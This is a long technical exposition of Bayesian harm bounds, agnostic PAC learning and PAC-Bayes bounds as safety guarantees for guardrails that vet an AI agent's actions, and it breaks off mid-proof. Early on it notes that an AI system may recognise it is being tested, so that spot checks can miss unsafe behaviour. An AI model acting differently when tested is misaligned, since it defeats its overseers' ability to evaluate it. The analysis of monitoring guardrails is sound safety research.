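# PAC-Bayesian and agnostic learning bounds as safety guarantees that do not assume a true hypothesis

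## What does a Bayesian bound on harm assume about the truth?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a rule chosen on past data will do on new data. It typically proves bounds, which state that, with a given confidence, the rule's error rate on new data is below a certain number. Some AI safety researchers want similar bounds on the probability that an AI system will cause harm, but several of the bounds they propose hold only if the accounts of the world that the system considers include the true one. Agnostic learning and PAC-Bayes (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") don't need that assumption. Agnostic learning bounds how far a learner falls short of the best rule available to it, and PAC-Bayes bounds average error directly from labelled examples.

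When an AI agent proposes an action, a second program, called a guardrail, has to accept or reject it before it is carried out. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give examples of questions a guardrail would have to answer, such as whether running a piece of source code will pose a security risk, or whether steering left will keep a car from hitting a child. Testing the agent in advance does not settle such questions. Yoshua Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, calls these tests spot checks. A test can reveal a problem, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because conditions in deployment differ, attackers are inventive, and a system may recognise that it is being tested. Bengio wants an upper bound on the probability of harm for each action in its context, computed when the decision is made.

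### Terms and a running example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate rules, each of which accepts or rejects any action. People have labelled 10,000 past actions as harmful or harmless, and the developer uses these labels to choose one rule as the guardrail. The developer wants to make a statement about that rule with 95% confidence, meaning that the method would produce a false statement for at most 5% of the data sets that could have been collected.

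The 1,000 rules are the hypothesis class, the set of candidates the learner considers. The loss for each decision here is 1 if the rule accepts a harmful action or rejects a harmless one, and 0 otherwise. A rule's risk is its expected loss on a fresh action from a stated distribution. Its empirical risk is its average loss on the available data, so a rule that errs on 300 of the 10,000 labelled actions has an empirical risk of 3%. Many results that relate risk to empirical risk require i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) data, meaning that each example is drawn independently from the same distribution. An agent's actions seldom meet this condition, because each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next.

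Realizability is the assumption that the class contains the true data-generating process or, in classification, a rule that makes no errors. Under misspecification, every hypothesis in the class is false. In the running example, no one would expect any of the 1,000 rules for judging an AI agent's actions to be right every time, so misspecification is the normal case.

Guarantees can also be relative or absolute. A relative guarantee bounds how much worse the learner does than some comparator, often the best-in-class risk L*, which is the lowest risk that any hypothesis in the class attains. If the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 8% of actions, a guarantee of coming within two percentage points allows a risk of 10%. An absolute guarantee bounds the risk, or the probability of harm, directly. Anyone approving a guardrail needs an absolute guarantee, because a relative one can hold even when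 every rule in the class performs badly.

A Bayesian learner keeps all the hypotheses and puts weights on them. The weights before the data are the prior, and the weights after are the posterior. Each hypothesis is now a theory that assigns a probability to everything the learner may observe. Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 1,000 rules is based on a theory that assigns every action a probability of harm, and the rule rejects any action whose probability is above some threshold. Each theory starts with a prior weight of 1 in 1,000.

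### How the bound works

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts with several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though we don't know which. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm is risky because the average can be far too low. If nine theories put the probability of harm from an action at 1% and the tenth, which is correct, puts it at 60%, the average is about 7%. The highest estimate cannot be too low, because it is at least as high as the correct theory's estimate.

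With 1,000 theories, or infinitely many, some will be absurd, and a guardrail that required safety under every theory would reject everything. It has to ignore implausible theories without ever excluding the true one. The proof therefore depends on how low the posterior weight of the true theory can fall.

Let the class be countable, and let each theory assign probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so that later observations may depend on earlier ones in any way at all. One theory is true, in the sense that the observations come from it. Write w₀ for its prior weight and wₜ for its weight after t observations. The true theory gave the next observation z a probability p(z), and the weighted average of all the theories gave it m(z). Bayes' rule then says

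wₜ₊₁ = wₜ × p(z) / m(z), and so 1/wₜ₊₁ = (1/wₜ) × m(z) / p(z).

The next observation is z with probability p(z), so each possible z contributes p(z) × m(z) / p(z) = m(z) to the average of m(z) / p(z). These contributions add up to at most 1, so 1/wₜ does not rise on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

That cancellation requires realizability. The first p(z) is how often the world produces z, the second is the probability that a theory in the class gave to z, and they cancel only if they are the same function. The starting value 1/w₀ also depends on this assumption, because it is finite only if the true theory has positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues state this condition for all their results on non-i.i.d. data.

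Suppose two theories start with equal weight. The true one gives harm a 20% probability, and its rival gives it 5%. The inverse of the true theory's weight is 2. If harm occurs, the true theory's weight rises to 0.8 and its inverse falls to 1.25. If no harm occurs, the weight falls to about 0.457 and the inverse rises to 2.1875. Since harm has a true probability of 0.2, the average inverse after one observation is 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 2.1875 = 2, the same as before.

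The next step uses an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1/w₀ has at most a (1/w₀)/λ probability of ever reaching λ. Setting λ to 1/(δw₀) makes that bound δ, so the true theory's weight stays at or above δw₀ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues explain the inequality using a share price. If nobody can expect to profit from holding a share, the chance that its price ever rises to twenty times its starting value is at most one in twenty, because otherwise buying it and waiting would make money on average. In the running example, w₀ is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, so with probability at least 95% the true theory keeps a weight of at least 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000.

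What remains is to build a set of theories that is sure to include anything with that much weight. The construction comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, who used it for a program that imitates a person. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The combined weight never exceeds 1, so every theory with weight α or more gets in. If α is below δw₀, the true theory belongs to this credible set at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ. Therefore

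probability of harm under the true theory ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory in the credible set.

The inequality holds simultaneously for all actions and times, because it can fail only if the true theory drops out of the credible set. This is much stronger than a bound on average error, since a guardrail with an average error of 1% might make all its errors on the kind of action that matters most. The credible-set bound covers every kind of action, but it depends on assuming realizability.

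Bengio and colleagues also prove a cruder bound that needs no credible set. It is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability for any single theory, divided by δw₀. In the running example, dividing by δw₀ means multiplying by 20,000, so a theory with half the posterior weight and a harm probability of 1% would give a bound of 100. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is no smaller than the largest possible value, which for a probability is 1.

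A simpler result holds for i.i.d. data. If all the theories are distinct, the posterior concentrates on the true one, and after some number N of observations, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability gives an upper bound without any division. The theorem gives no value for N, so a developer with 10,000 labels cannot tell from it whether that is enough. The credible-set bound, by contrast, is valid from the first observation.

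In general, a cleverer proof could not keep the true theory's weight higher and so allow a smaller set. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories, in which a particular first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under its rival. After that, both theories predict the same fair coin. With probability δ, that first observation occurs and cuts the true theory's weight to roughly δ times its prior (if the prior was small), and no later observation can restore it.

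### When the true rate is outside the class

Suppose the class contains only two theories, one in which every action has a 1% chance of causing harm and one in which every action has a 5% chance. The true rate is 20%. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the credible set, so it can never exceed 5%, however much data is collected. The posterior concentrates on the 5% theory because it is closer to the truth, and after 100 labelled actions the odds in its favour are typically in the trillions. A guardrail that uses this bound to reject actions with more than a 10% chance of harm therefore accepts every action. About 2,000 of the next 10,000 actions cause harm, whereas the bound allowed for about 500.

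The proof fails at the step that assumes realizability. The theory with the 20% rate has a prior weight of zero, so its inverse weight is infinite from the start and Ville's inequality cannot bound it. The posterior doesn't reveal the problem either, because its weights only compare the theories in the class with one another. Counting the harmful actions would reveal it. If the 5% theory were true, 10,000 labelled actions would include about 500 harmful ones, with a standard deviation of about 22, but the developer would count about 2,000.

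The posterior may also never settle. In another example from Bengio and colleagues, the true coin is fair but has no prior weight, and the class contains two coins biased equally in opposite directions. The log of the ratio between their posterior weights follows a random walk, so the learner becomes nearly certain of one coin, then of the other, and keeps switching forever.

The bound can also fail, less visibly, over the meaning of harm. The true theory has to be right about which outcomes are harmful as well as about what the learner will observe, and observations may provide no evidence about which outcomes are harmful. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories that differ only in whether the harm variable marks harm that has occurred or harm that somebody has recorded. As long as the records are correct, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of evidence will move the ratio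 of their weights from its prior value. The bound still holds if α is small enough to keep both theories in the credible set. But if the class contains only the theory about records, the guardrail bounds the probability of recorded harm, and counting labels would not reveal the problem.

### The requirement in LawZero's 2026 safety case

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit whose scientific director is Bengio, is developing a predictor without goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the theory. The predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language, mathematics and code. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it does not, and withholds the answer when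 the increase is too large.

This design explicitly requires realizability. Its hypotheses are causal models, which specify how each variable in the world depends on its causes and on chance. A model is correct if conditioning the prior on it reproduces the true distribution exactly. Under Requirement 3.11, the class must contain at least one correct model, and a separate clause gives every model in the class a positive prior weight. The earlier proof relied on the same two conditions.

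Bengio and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that the class is expressive enough to include every known scientific model. Its models may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, and a model's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description. They also appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step procedure.

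Bengio and colleagues state that safety in their 2026 paper is relative to the Bayesian posterior, not to the true distribution. The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, where danger is measured by the probability of harm that the ideal posterior assigns to deploying that predictor behind its guardrail. If the ideal posterior puts harm at 5% where the true rate is 20%, a predictor that copies the posterior perfectly will report 5% without violating the theorem. The proof does not use Requirement 3.11, which matters for inferring real-world safety from safety under the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

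They add a condition that they call guardrail adequacy. It requires that when a guardrail using the ideal posterior approves a run of releases one at a time, their small risks do not add up to an unacceptable increase in harm. The condition is sensible, but they also compute that increase with the posterior, so a posterior that fails to account for a hazard can satisfy it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee.

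### A class can contain the truth and still be useless

The expressiveness of the hypothesis class is a fairly good argument that it contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the same assumption for an earlier cautious agent, and consider it innocuous if the class includes every world-model whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. But a class that contains every known scientific model may still not contain the true one. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what procedures can compute, so the claim that the process generating the data is computable is a further assumption. Bengio hedges on this point in an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, where he says that the class would include a correct hypothesis, or at least the best one a human could conceive. The best conceivable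 hypothesis may still be false, and the cancellation in the proof needs the exact probabilities.

The bigger difficulty is that prior weights add up to 1, so each theory a designer adds to make sure the truth is included takes weight from the others. The bound depends on the true theory's weight through α. A prior that halves with each extra bit of description gives an L-bit program a weight of about 2 to the power −L. If the true theory is such a program, a credible set valid at 95% confidence must include theories with as little as a twentieth of that weight.

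How much this matters depends on how quickly evidence removes false theories. With i.i.d. data, each observation increases the log of the ratio between the true theory's weight and a rival's by, on average, the KL divergence of the rival from the truth, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the true rate of harm is 1%, a theory with a rate of 1.5% is about 0.00096 nats away, so after 10,000 labels it is on average 9.6 nats behind. In the running example, a rival that starts with the same weight as the true theory leaves the credible set when it is about 9.9 nats behind, so this one is still just inside. The table repeats the calculation for true theories with less prior weight, again for a rival that starts with the same weight.

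| Where the true theory sits | Its prior weight | α must be below | Highest harm rate still in the set after 10,000 labels (true rate 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 equally weighted theories | 0.001 | 0.00005 | about 1.5% |
| A program of 100 bits | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 4 × 10⁻³² | about 2.7% |
| A program of 10,000 bits | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰¹² | about 53% |

A theory that correctly predicts the effects of an AI agent's actions would surely be longer than 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 bytes, or less than a page of text. Even for a 10,000-bit theory, the bound after 10,000 labels can be as high as 53% for an action whose true probability of harm is 1%. The bound is valid, but a guardrail that used it would reject almost every action.

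The problem is worse for new kinds of action, because old data may never rule out the rival theories. Adding a clause to the true theory that says one particular untried action leads to disaster produces a rival that fits every past observation equally well. If the clause takes 200 bits to state, the rival keeps a weight of 2 to the power −200 relative to the true theory, however much data arrive, until somebody tries the action. That weight is tiny but far above the threshold that a 10,000-bit true theory requires, so the rival stays in the credible set and the bound on harm for the new action is 100%. The same construction works for every untried action. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this problem first among the open problems in their 2024 paper, noting that simple theories that agree with an arbitrarily large data set may still classify harmless actions as harmful.

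A designer might raise α until the guardrail lets useful actions through, but the theorem no longer applies once α exceeds δw₀. Nobody knows the value of δw₀, because w₀ is the prior weight of a theory that nobody has identified. In a small bandit simulation by Bengio and colleagues, the bound held more often than the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's prior weight and concede that this weight "will have to be estimated". In a toy example with about half a million models, they set α at 10⁻¹⁴. They also point out that program lengths depend on the programming language, and that there is no clear principle for choosing one. Changing the language changes w₀, and therefore the confidence that a given α can support.

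Bengio's partial answer is that a theory humans already hold can have a short description, because a program with access to the scientific literature need only cite it. Picking out one paper among 100 million takes about 27 bits, so a theory that combines fifty known results might need some 1,300 bits for the references, plus the bits to connect them. This could enormously raise the prior weight of the truth for hazards that science already understands, but it does less for hazards that nobody has described. It also shortens the alarming clauses, which can draw on the same literature, so the amended theories stay in the credible set as long as the clause is shorter than the theory it amends.

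All of this assumes that the system can compute the posterior, which is impossible when the hypothesis class contains all programs. LawZero plans to train a neural network to approximate it. Bengio sorts the errors of such a network into three groups and regards one as really dangerous, the missing mode, in which the network gives almost no weight to a hypothesis that deserves high posterior weight. Sampling from the network does not reveal the error, because the network rarely generates that hypothesis. A missing mode has the same effect on the bound as a missing theory, because only the hypotheses that the trained network can find count. The expressiveness of language and code does not show that the truth is among them. Bengio proposes to search more widely over hypotheses during training and to make sure that the network covers every theory in the human literature, so that it would miss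 only what humans also miss.

In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues also suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data, because a complete theory is too large to search over at run time. These explanations would be like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong before they take a risk. Such bounds might remove the need for a prior that gives positive weight to one complete, correct theory of the data, but Bengio and colleagues do not derive any there.

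## What does agnostic learning guarantee when no hypothesis is true?

The Bayesian bound on harm requires the true theory to be in the class because its proof compares the world's probabilities with those assigned by one of the theories. Agnostic learning doesn't use this comparison. It only requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class, even if that rule is wrong.

In Leslie Valiant's original PAC model (1984), some rule in the class labels every example correctly. In *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994), Kearns, Schapire and Sellie wanted to assume almost nothing about where the labels come from, and built on David Haussler's more general model (1992). They chose the word "agnostic" because the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation.

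A hypothesis class is agnostically PAC learnable if some algorithm and some function n(ε, δ) meet the following condition. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and for every distribution of labelled examples, an algorithm that receives at least n(ε, δ) independent examples from the distribution returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule ĥ whose risk L(ĥ) satisfies

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + ε.

The function n does not depend on the distribution, so a developer can calculate how many labels to collect without knowing how the actions arise or what makes them harmful. The labels may be inconsistent, as when two reviewers disagree about the same action. If L* is zero, the condition becomes the ordinary PAC guarantee. The examples must still be independent draws from a single distribution. Kearns and colleagues did not try to remove this assumption, but regret bounds for sequential prediction can hold without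 it.

### A proof for finite classes

The simplest agnostic learner returns the rule with the fewest errors on the training data, a method called empirical risk minimisation. *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs* (Krishnamurthy, 2017) gives the standard proof that this works for any finite class of rules.

Take a single rule h, fixed before anyone sees the data. Each of the n examples is an independent trial on which h errs with probability L(h), and the empirical risk L̂(h) is the fraction of trials on which it errs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray from its expected value:

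probability that L̂(h) and L(h) differ by more than t ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With 10,000 labels, the chance that one rule's empirical risk differs from its true risk by more than two percentage points is at most 0.00067, or about 1 in 1,500.

But the developer chooses the rule after seeing the data, and picks the one that looks best. Among 1,000 rules, a few will look better than they are by luck, and the choice favours exactly those. The proof therefore needs a statement about all the rules at once. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so the chance that any rule in a class of size |H| is off by more than t is at most 2|H| exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives

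t = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n ).

In the running example, ln(2 × 1,000 / 0.05) is about 10.6 and t is about 0.023. With probability at least 95%, all 1,000 rules have an empirical risk within 2.3 percentage points of their true risk. This property is called uniform convergence.

Now let ĥ be the rule with the lowest empirical risk and h* the rule with the lowest true risk. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + t ≤ L̂(h*) + t ≤ L(h*) + 2t = L* + 2t.

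Uniform convergence justifies the outer two inequalities. The middle one holds because no rule makes fewer training errors than ĥ. In the running example, 2t is about 4.6 percentage points, so if the best of the 1,000 rules errs on 8% of actions, the chosen rule errs on at most about 12.6%.

No step in this argument refers to a true rule or to the process that produced the labels. The size of the class affects the margin only through its logarithm, so a developer with a million candidate rules instead of 1,000 would have a margin of 5.9 points instead of 4.6.

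### The price of dropping realizability

For a margin of one percentage point, the formula requires about 212,000 labels. If one of the 1,000 rules were known to be perfect, 991 labels would be enough, because the developer could reject any rule that made a single mistake. A rule with a risk above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). Applying the union bound again gives a requirement of ln(|H|/δ)/ε labels. In the agnostic case, every rule makes mistakes, so the developer has to estimate error rates precisely enough to compare them. Halving the uncertainty in an estimated rate takes four times as much data, so the requirement grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

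Many useful classes are infinite, such as all the thresholds that a guardrail might apply to a numerical risk score. For these, the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, replaces the logarithm. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces those labels, and d is the size of the largest set it shatters. A threshold can accept or reject any single action, but no threshold rejects the lower-scoring of two actions while accepting the higher-scoring one, so the infinite class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1. The 1,000 rules have a VC dimension of at most 9, because shattering ten actions takes 1,024 rules.

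Up to constant factors, the best possible learner needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples with realizability and (d + log(1/δ))/ε² without it. The 1/ε² rate is too pessimistic between these extremes, when the best rule errs but only rarely, as might be true of a carefully designed guardrail. Chance distorts comparisons between good rules much less than comparisons between mediocre ones. In 10,000 examples, a rule with a risk of 8% makes about 800 errors, with a standard deviation of about 27, while a rule with a risk of 0.1% makes about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3.

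A lower bound that goes back to a 1996 textbook by Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi shows how much L* can matter. For every learner, there are a class of VC dimension d and a distribution with best-in-class risk L* on which, with probability at least δ, the learner's risk exceeds L* by at least a constant times

√( L*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n.

The second term dominates when L* is close to zero, and the first when L* is large. A learner that attained this rate would need on the order of (d + log(1/δ)) × (L*/ε² + 1/ε) examples to come within ε of the best rule. If ε is one percentage point, the second factor is 100 when L* is zero, 200 when L* is 1%, and 900 when L* is 8%. As long as L* is no larger than ε, dropping the realizability assumption increases the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor.

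### Attaining the best rate

For a long time nobody knew whether any learner could attain this rate for every L*. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) showed in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* that empirical risk minimisation cannot. In the worst case, for small L* that is not too close to zero, its excess error over L* is too large by a factor of √ln(1/L*), which is about 2.1 when L* is 1%. The same is true of any other learner that must return a rule from the class.

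The proof uses roughly d/L* inputs, all of which should be accepted, and a class in which every rule rejects exactly d of them. A learner confined to the class has to choose which d inputs to get wrong, and does best by choosing the least common ones. With so many inputs, some common ones will look rare in the sample by chance, and the learner will choose some of those. A learner that may return a rule from outside the class can avoid these errors by accepting every input.

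Hanneke and colleagues also built a learner that avoids the extra factor by searching for pairs of near-best rules that often disagree. Suppose two rules each have a risk of 8% and disagree on 4% of actions. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreements account for 4 of their combined 16 percentage points of error. The other 12 points come from actions that both get wrong, counted twice, so both err on 6% of all actions, or 6.25% of those on which they agree. The agreed actions are therefore an easier problem than the original. The learner repeats the search on them, then trains one final rule for the agreed actions and another for the disputed ones. If it finds no such pair, all the near-best rules are much alike, and the one with the fewest training errors is good enough.

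The bound for this learner has a factor of ln⁵(n/d) on its second term, which is about 17,000 when n is 10,000 and d is 9. It therefore fell short of the optimal rate when L* was very small. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, removed this factor in August 2026. For every δ up to 1/2, their learner satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) ≤ L* + 7·10⁸ × ( √( L*(d + log(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / n ).

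This matches the lower bound up to a constant at every fixed L*. The learner does not need to know L* or δ, and it may return a rule from outside the class.

The difficulty was to keep the coefficient of L* at exactly one. Methods from the realizable case often multiply the learner's risk by a constant, which does no harm when L* is zero, but a factor of two would turn a best-in-class risk of 8% into 16%. Mathiasen and colleagues begin with a procedure that hides one label at a time and predicts it from the other examples. With one label hidden, two complete labellings of the data remain possible, and the procedure picks one of them. They prove that some fixed scheme of picks keeps the number of wrong predictions, for any labelling of the data, to at most

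M + 120√(dM) + 7202d,

where M is the smallest number of errors that any rule in the class makes on the data. An earlier argument by Philip Long had a coefficient of 15 on M, which would turn 8% into a vacuous 120%. To get from this procedure to a single rule, Mathiasen and colleagues average the predictions it makes from longer and longer initial stretches of the data. They then use about a third of the examples to choose the cut-off that converts the average into one label or the other.

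The theorem establishes how the number of examples has to grow, but its constant of 7·10⁸ is too large to give a usable number. With d = 9, L* = 8% and 95% confidence, the bound guarantees a margin of one percentage point only after about 5 × 10²¹ labels, compared with 212,000 under the elementary proof for finite classes.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies labels without noise, where each input has one correct label but the labelling function need not belong to the class. The number of examples needed depends on the diameter K of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of its rules disagree. If K is finite and d is fixed, on the order of K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the previous bound was K/ε. The learner memorises the labels it has seen and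 uses a rule from the class for everything else. If K is infinite, the requirement still grows as 1/ε², as Shai Ben-David and Ruth Urner showed in 2014. Thresholds on a continuous risk score have an infinite diameter, because two different thresholds disagree on every score between them. The developer of a guardrail that uses such a threshold would therefore still need on the order of 1/ε² examples, even if the reviewers were perfectly consistent.

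*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) covers rules that are undefined on some inputs. For example, a rule for judging source code might be undefined on an email, and this counts as an error. Minimising training error can fail for classes of such rules, and the best previous bound exceeded the lower bound by a factor of about log²(d/ε). Zou's learner removes that factor, so partial rules, like ordinary ones, need at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples.

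### When the best rule is bad

None of these theorems limits L*. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that if the truth is too complex for the class, even the best approximation may have a significant error. In the earlier example, the two theories put the probability of harm at 1% and 5%, but the true rate is 20%. Both theories lead the guardrail to accept everything, so its risk is 20%. The agnostic guarantee is true here, unlike the Bayesian bound, but it only limits the risk to at most 20% plus ε, and the developer would have to estimate the 20% from data.

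If the class contains no good rule, it can be enlarged until it does. Krishnamurthy divides a learner's excess risk over the best conceivable rule into approximation error, which is the gap between that rule and the best rule in the class, and estimation error, which is the gap between the best rule in the class and the one the learner returns. Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error but raises the bound on the estimation error. Suppose there are 20,000 possible actions, each with one correct label, and the class contains every way of labelling them. Then L* is zero, but the class has 2 to the power 20,000 members, and with 10,000 labels the margin 2t is about 1.67, which is vacuous.

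A better algorithm would not solve the problem with this class. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if there are at least twice as many possible inputs as training examples, every learner does badly on some distribution. Some rule makes no errors on that distribution, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of returning a rule with a risk of 12.5% or more.

The proof assumes that the 20,000 actions are equally likely and considers every possible labelling. The 10,000 training examples leave at least 10,000 actions unseen. For any unseen action, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that action. Both produce the same training data, so the learner gives the same answer for both and is wrong for exactly one. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen actions, and so on at least a quarter of all actions. This means at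 least one labelling gives it an expected risk of at least 25%. Because risk lies between 0 and 1, the risk under that labelling must be 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7.

A developer therefore has to choose the class using some knowledge of the problem. The Bayesian bound had a similar problem, because a class large enough to include the truth gave each theory very little prior weight. Dropping realizability doesn't solve this, since a class of all 10,000-bit programs would also make the agnostic margin vacuous after 10,000 labels. But a developer using the agnostic bound can choose a small class. Leaving out the truth may raise L*, but the guarantee remains valid.

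### When nobody can find the best rule

Besides getting enough labels, the learner has to find a rule with nearly the fewest training errors. A computer can try every rule in a class of 1,000, but this may be impractical for larger classes, even when the rules are simple.

Kearns and colleagues prove that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a conjunction whose risk is close to the lowest possible. A conjunction is a rule of the form "accept only if this condition and that condition hold". RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems widely believed to have none. The proof relies on set cover, the problem of finding the smallest number of sets that together include every object on a list.

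Suppose a guardrail accepts an action only if it passes every safety check that the developer has switched on. Each check catches some harmful actions and wrongly blocks one harmless action that no other check blocks. Missing a single harmful action adds more to the risk than blocking all those harmless ones. The best conjunction of checks is therefore the smallest one that catches every harmful action, and finding it means solving the set cover problem. This is just as hard when the learner is given the exact formula that produced the labels, so knowing the truth may not help it find the best simple approximation.

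This proof covers learners that must return a conjunction. For learners that may return any rule, Kearns and colleagues show that competing with the best conjunction is at least as hard as learning a formula that joins many conjunctions with "or" in the realizable case. Some other classes are easy to learn agnostically. Kearns and colleagues give an efficient method for piecewise functions of a single variable, and a developer who needs one threshold on one risk score can try every cut-off that divides the data differently.

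Computational difficulty affects only the middle inequality in the finite-class proof. If the training algorithm returns a rule whose training error is two percentage points above the minimum, the margin grows by two points, to 6.6 in the running example. The developer usually can't tell how large this excess is, because the minimum is unknown.

The first inequality, L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + t, holds for any rule the algorithm returns. A rule that errs on 3% of the 10,000 labelled actions has a risk of at most about 5.3%, with 95% confidence, whether or not a better rule exists. This guarantee is absolute, but t grows with the size of the class. Krishnamurthy notes that a computer typically stores each parameter of a rule in 64 bits, which makes every practical class finite. For a neural network with a million parameters, the class could contain as many as 2 to the power 64 million rules. With 10,000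 labels, t would then be about 47, which makes the bound uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1.

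## What does a PAC-Bayes bound guarantee?

The margin of 47 for a neural network comes from a bound that treats every rule in the class alike, including the vast majority that no training run would ever return. PAC-Bayes bounds let the developer favour some rules in advance. Before seeing the data, the developer spreads a total weight of 1 over the rules, and these weights are the prior P. After seeing the data, the developer picks a second set of weights, the posterior Q, by any method at all. The margin grows with the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

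KL(Q‖P) = average of ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) over rules h drawn from Q.

A posterior equal to the prior has a divergence of zero. A posterior with all its weight on one rule h has a divergence of ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the rule's prior weight. This is about 6.9 nats if the prior is uniform over 1,000 rules. If the developer had given that rule a tenth of the prior weight, the divergence would be 2.3 nats, but the other 999 rules would share the remaining nine tenths.

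### The prior need not be true

The approach goes back to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) and *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998). McAllester's simplest result is a union bound with unequal shares. Each rule h gets a share P(h)δ of the permitted failure probability, and the shares add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class then satisfies

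L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ).

This bound is useless for a continuous class, such as all thresholds on a risk score, because a prior spread evenly over infinitely many thresholds gives each one zero weight. McAllester therefore also bounded the average risk of a set of rules, weighted in proportion to the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the result to arbitrary posteriors.

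McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes the guarantee as "independent of any truth of the prior", meaning that the theorem assumes no relation between the prior and the distribution that produces the data. A developer can therefore use everything known about AI agents to weight the rules in the prior. If that knowledge is wrong, the bound will be large but still valid. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, likewise uses beliefs about the problem to design the learner. The bound assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution.

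A PAC-Bayes bound depends on the prior weight of the rule the developer chose, so the developer can look it up. The Bayesian bound on harm also contained a prior weight, w₀, but it was the weight of the true theory, which nobody can identify.

The one strict condition is that the prior must not depend on the data used to compute the bound. A developer can still learn a prior from some of the labelled data and compute the bound on the rest. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces this method to Seeger. It helps most when the hypothesis class is so large that any prior chosen without data would be far from any useful posterior.

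### The proof

The sharpest of the standard bounds uses a special case of the KL divergence, the one between two coins. For a coin that lands heads with probability q and another with probability p, it is

kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Write L(Q) for the average risk of a rule drawn from Q, and L̂(Q) for its average empirical risk. The Seeger–Maurer bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the n examples, every posterior Q satisfies

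kl( L̂(Q), L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

Seeger's version of the bound had n + 1 in place of 2√n. *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) proved the bound with the smaller term for eight or more examples.

**An exponential moment.** Take a single rule whose true risk is p. The probability that it makes exactly k errors on n examples is the number of ways to choose k examples out of n, times pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If it does make k errors, then

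exp( n·kl(k/n, p) ) = (k/n)ᵏ (1 − k/n)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / ( pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ).

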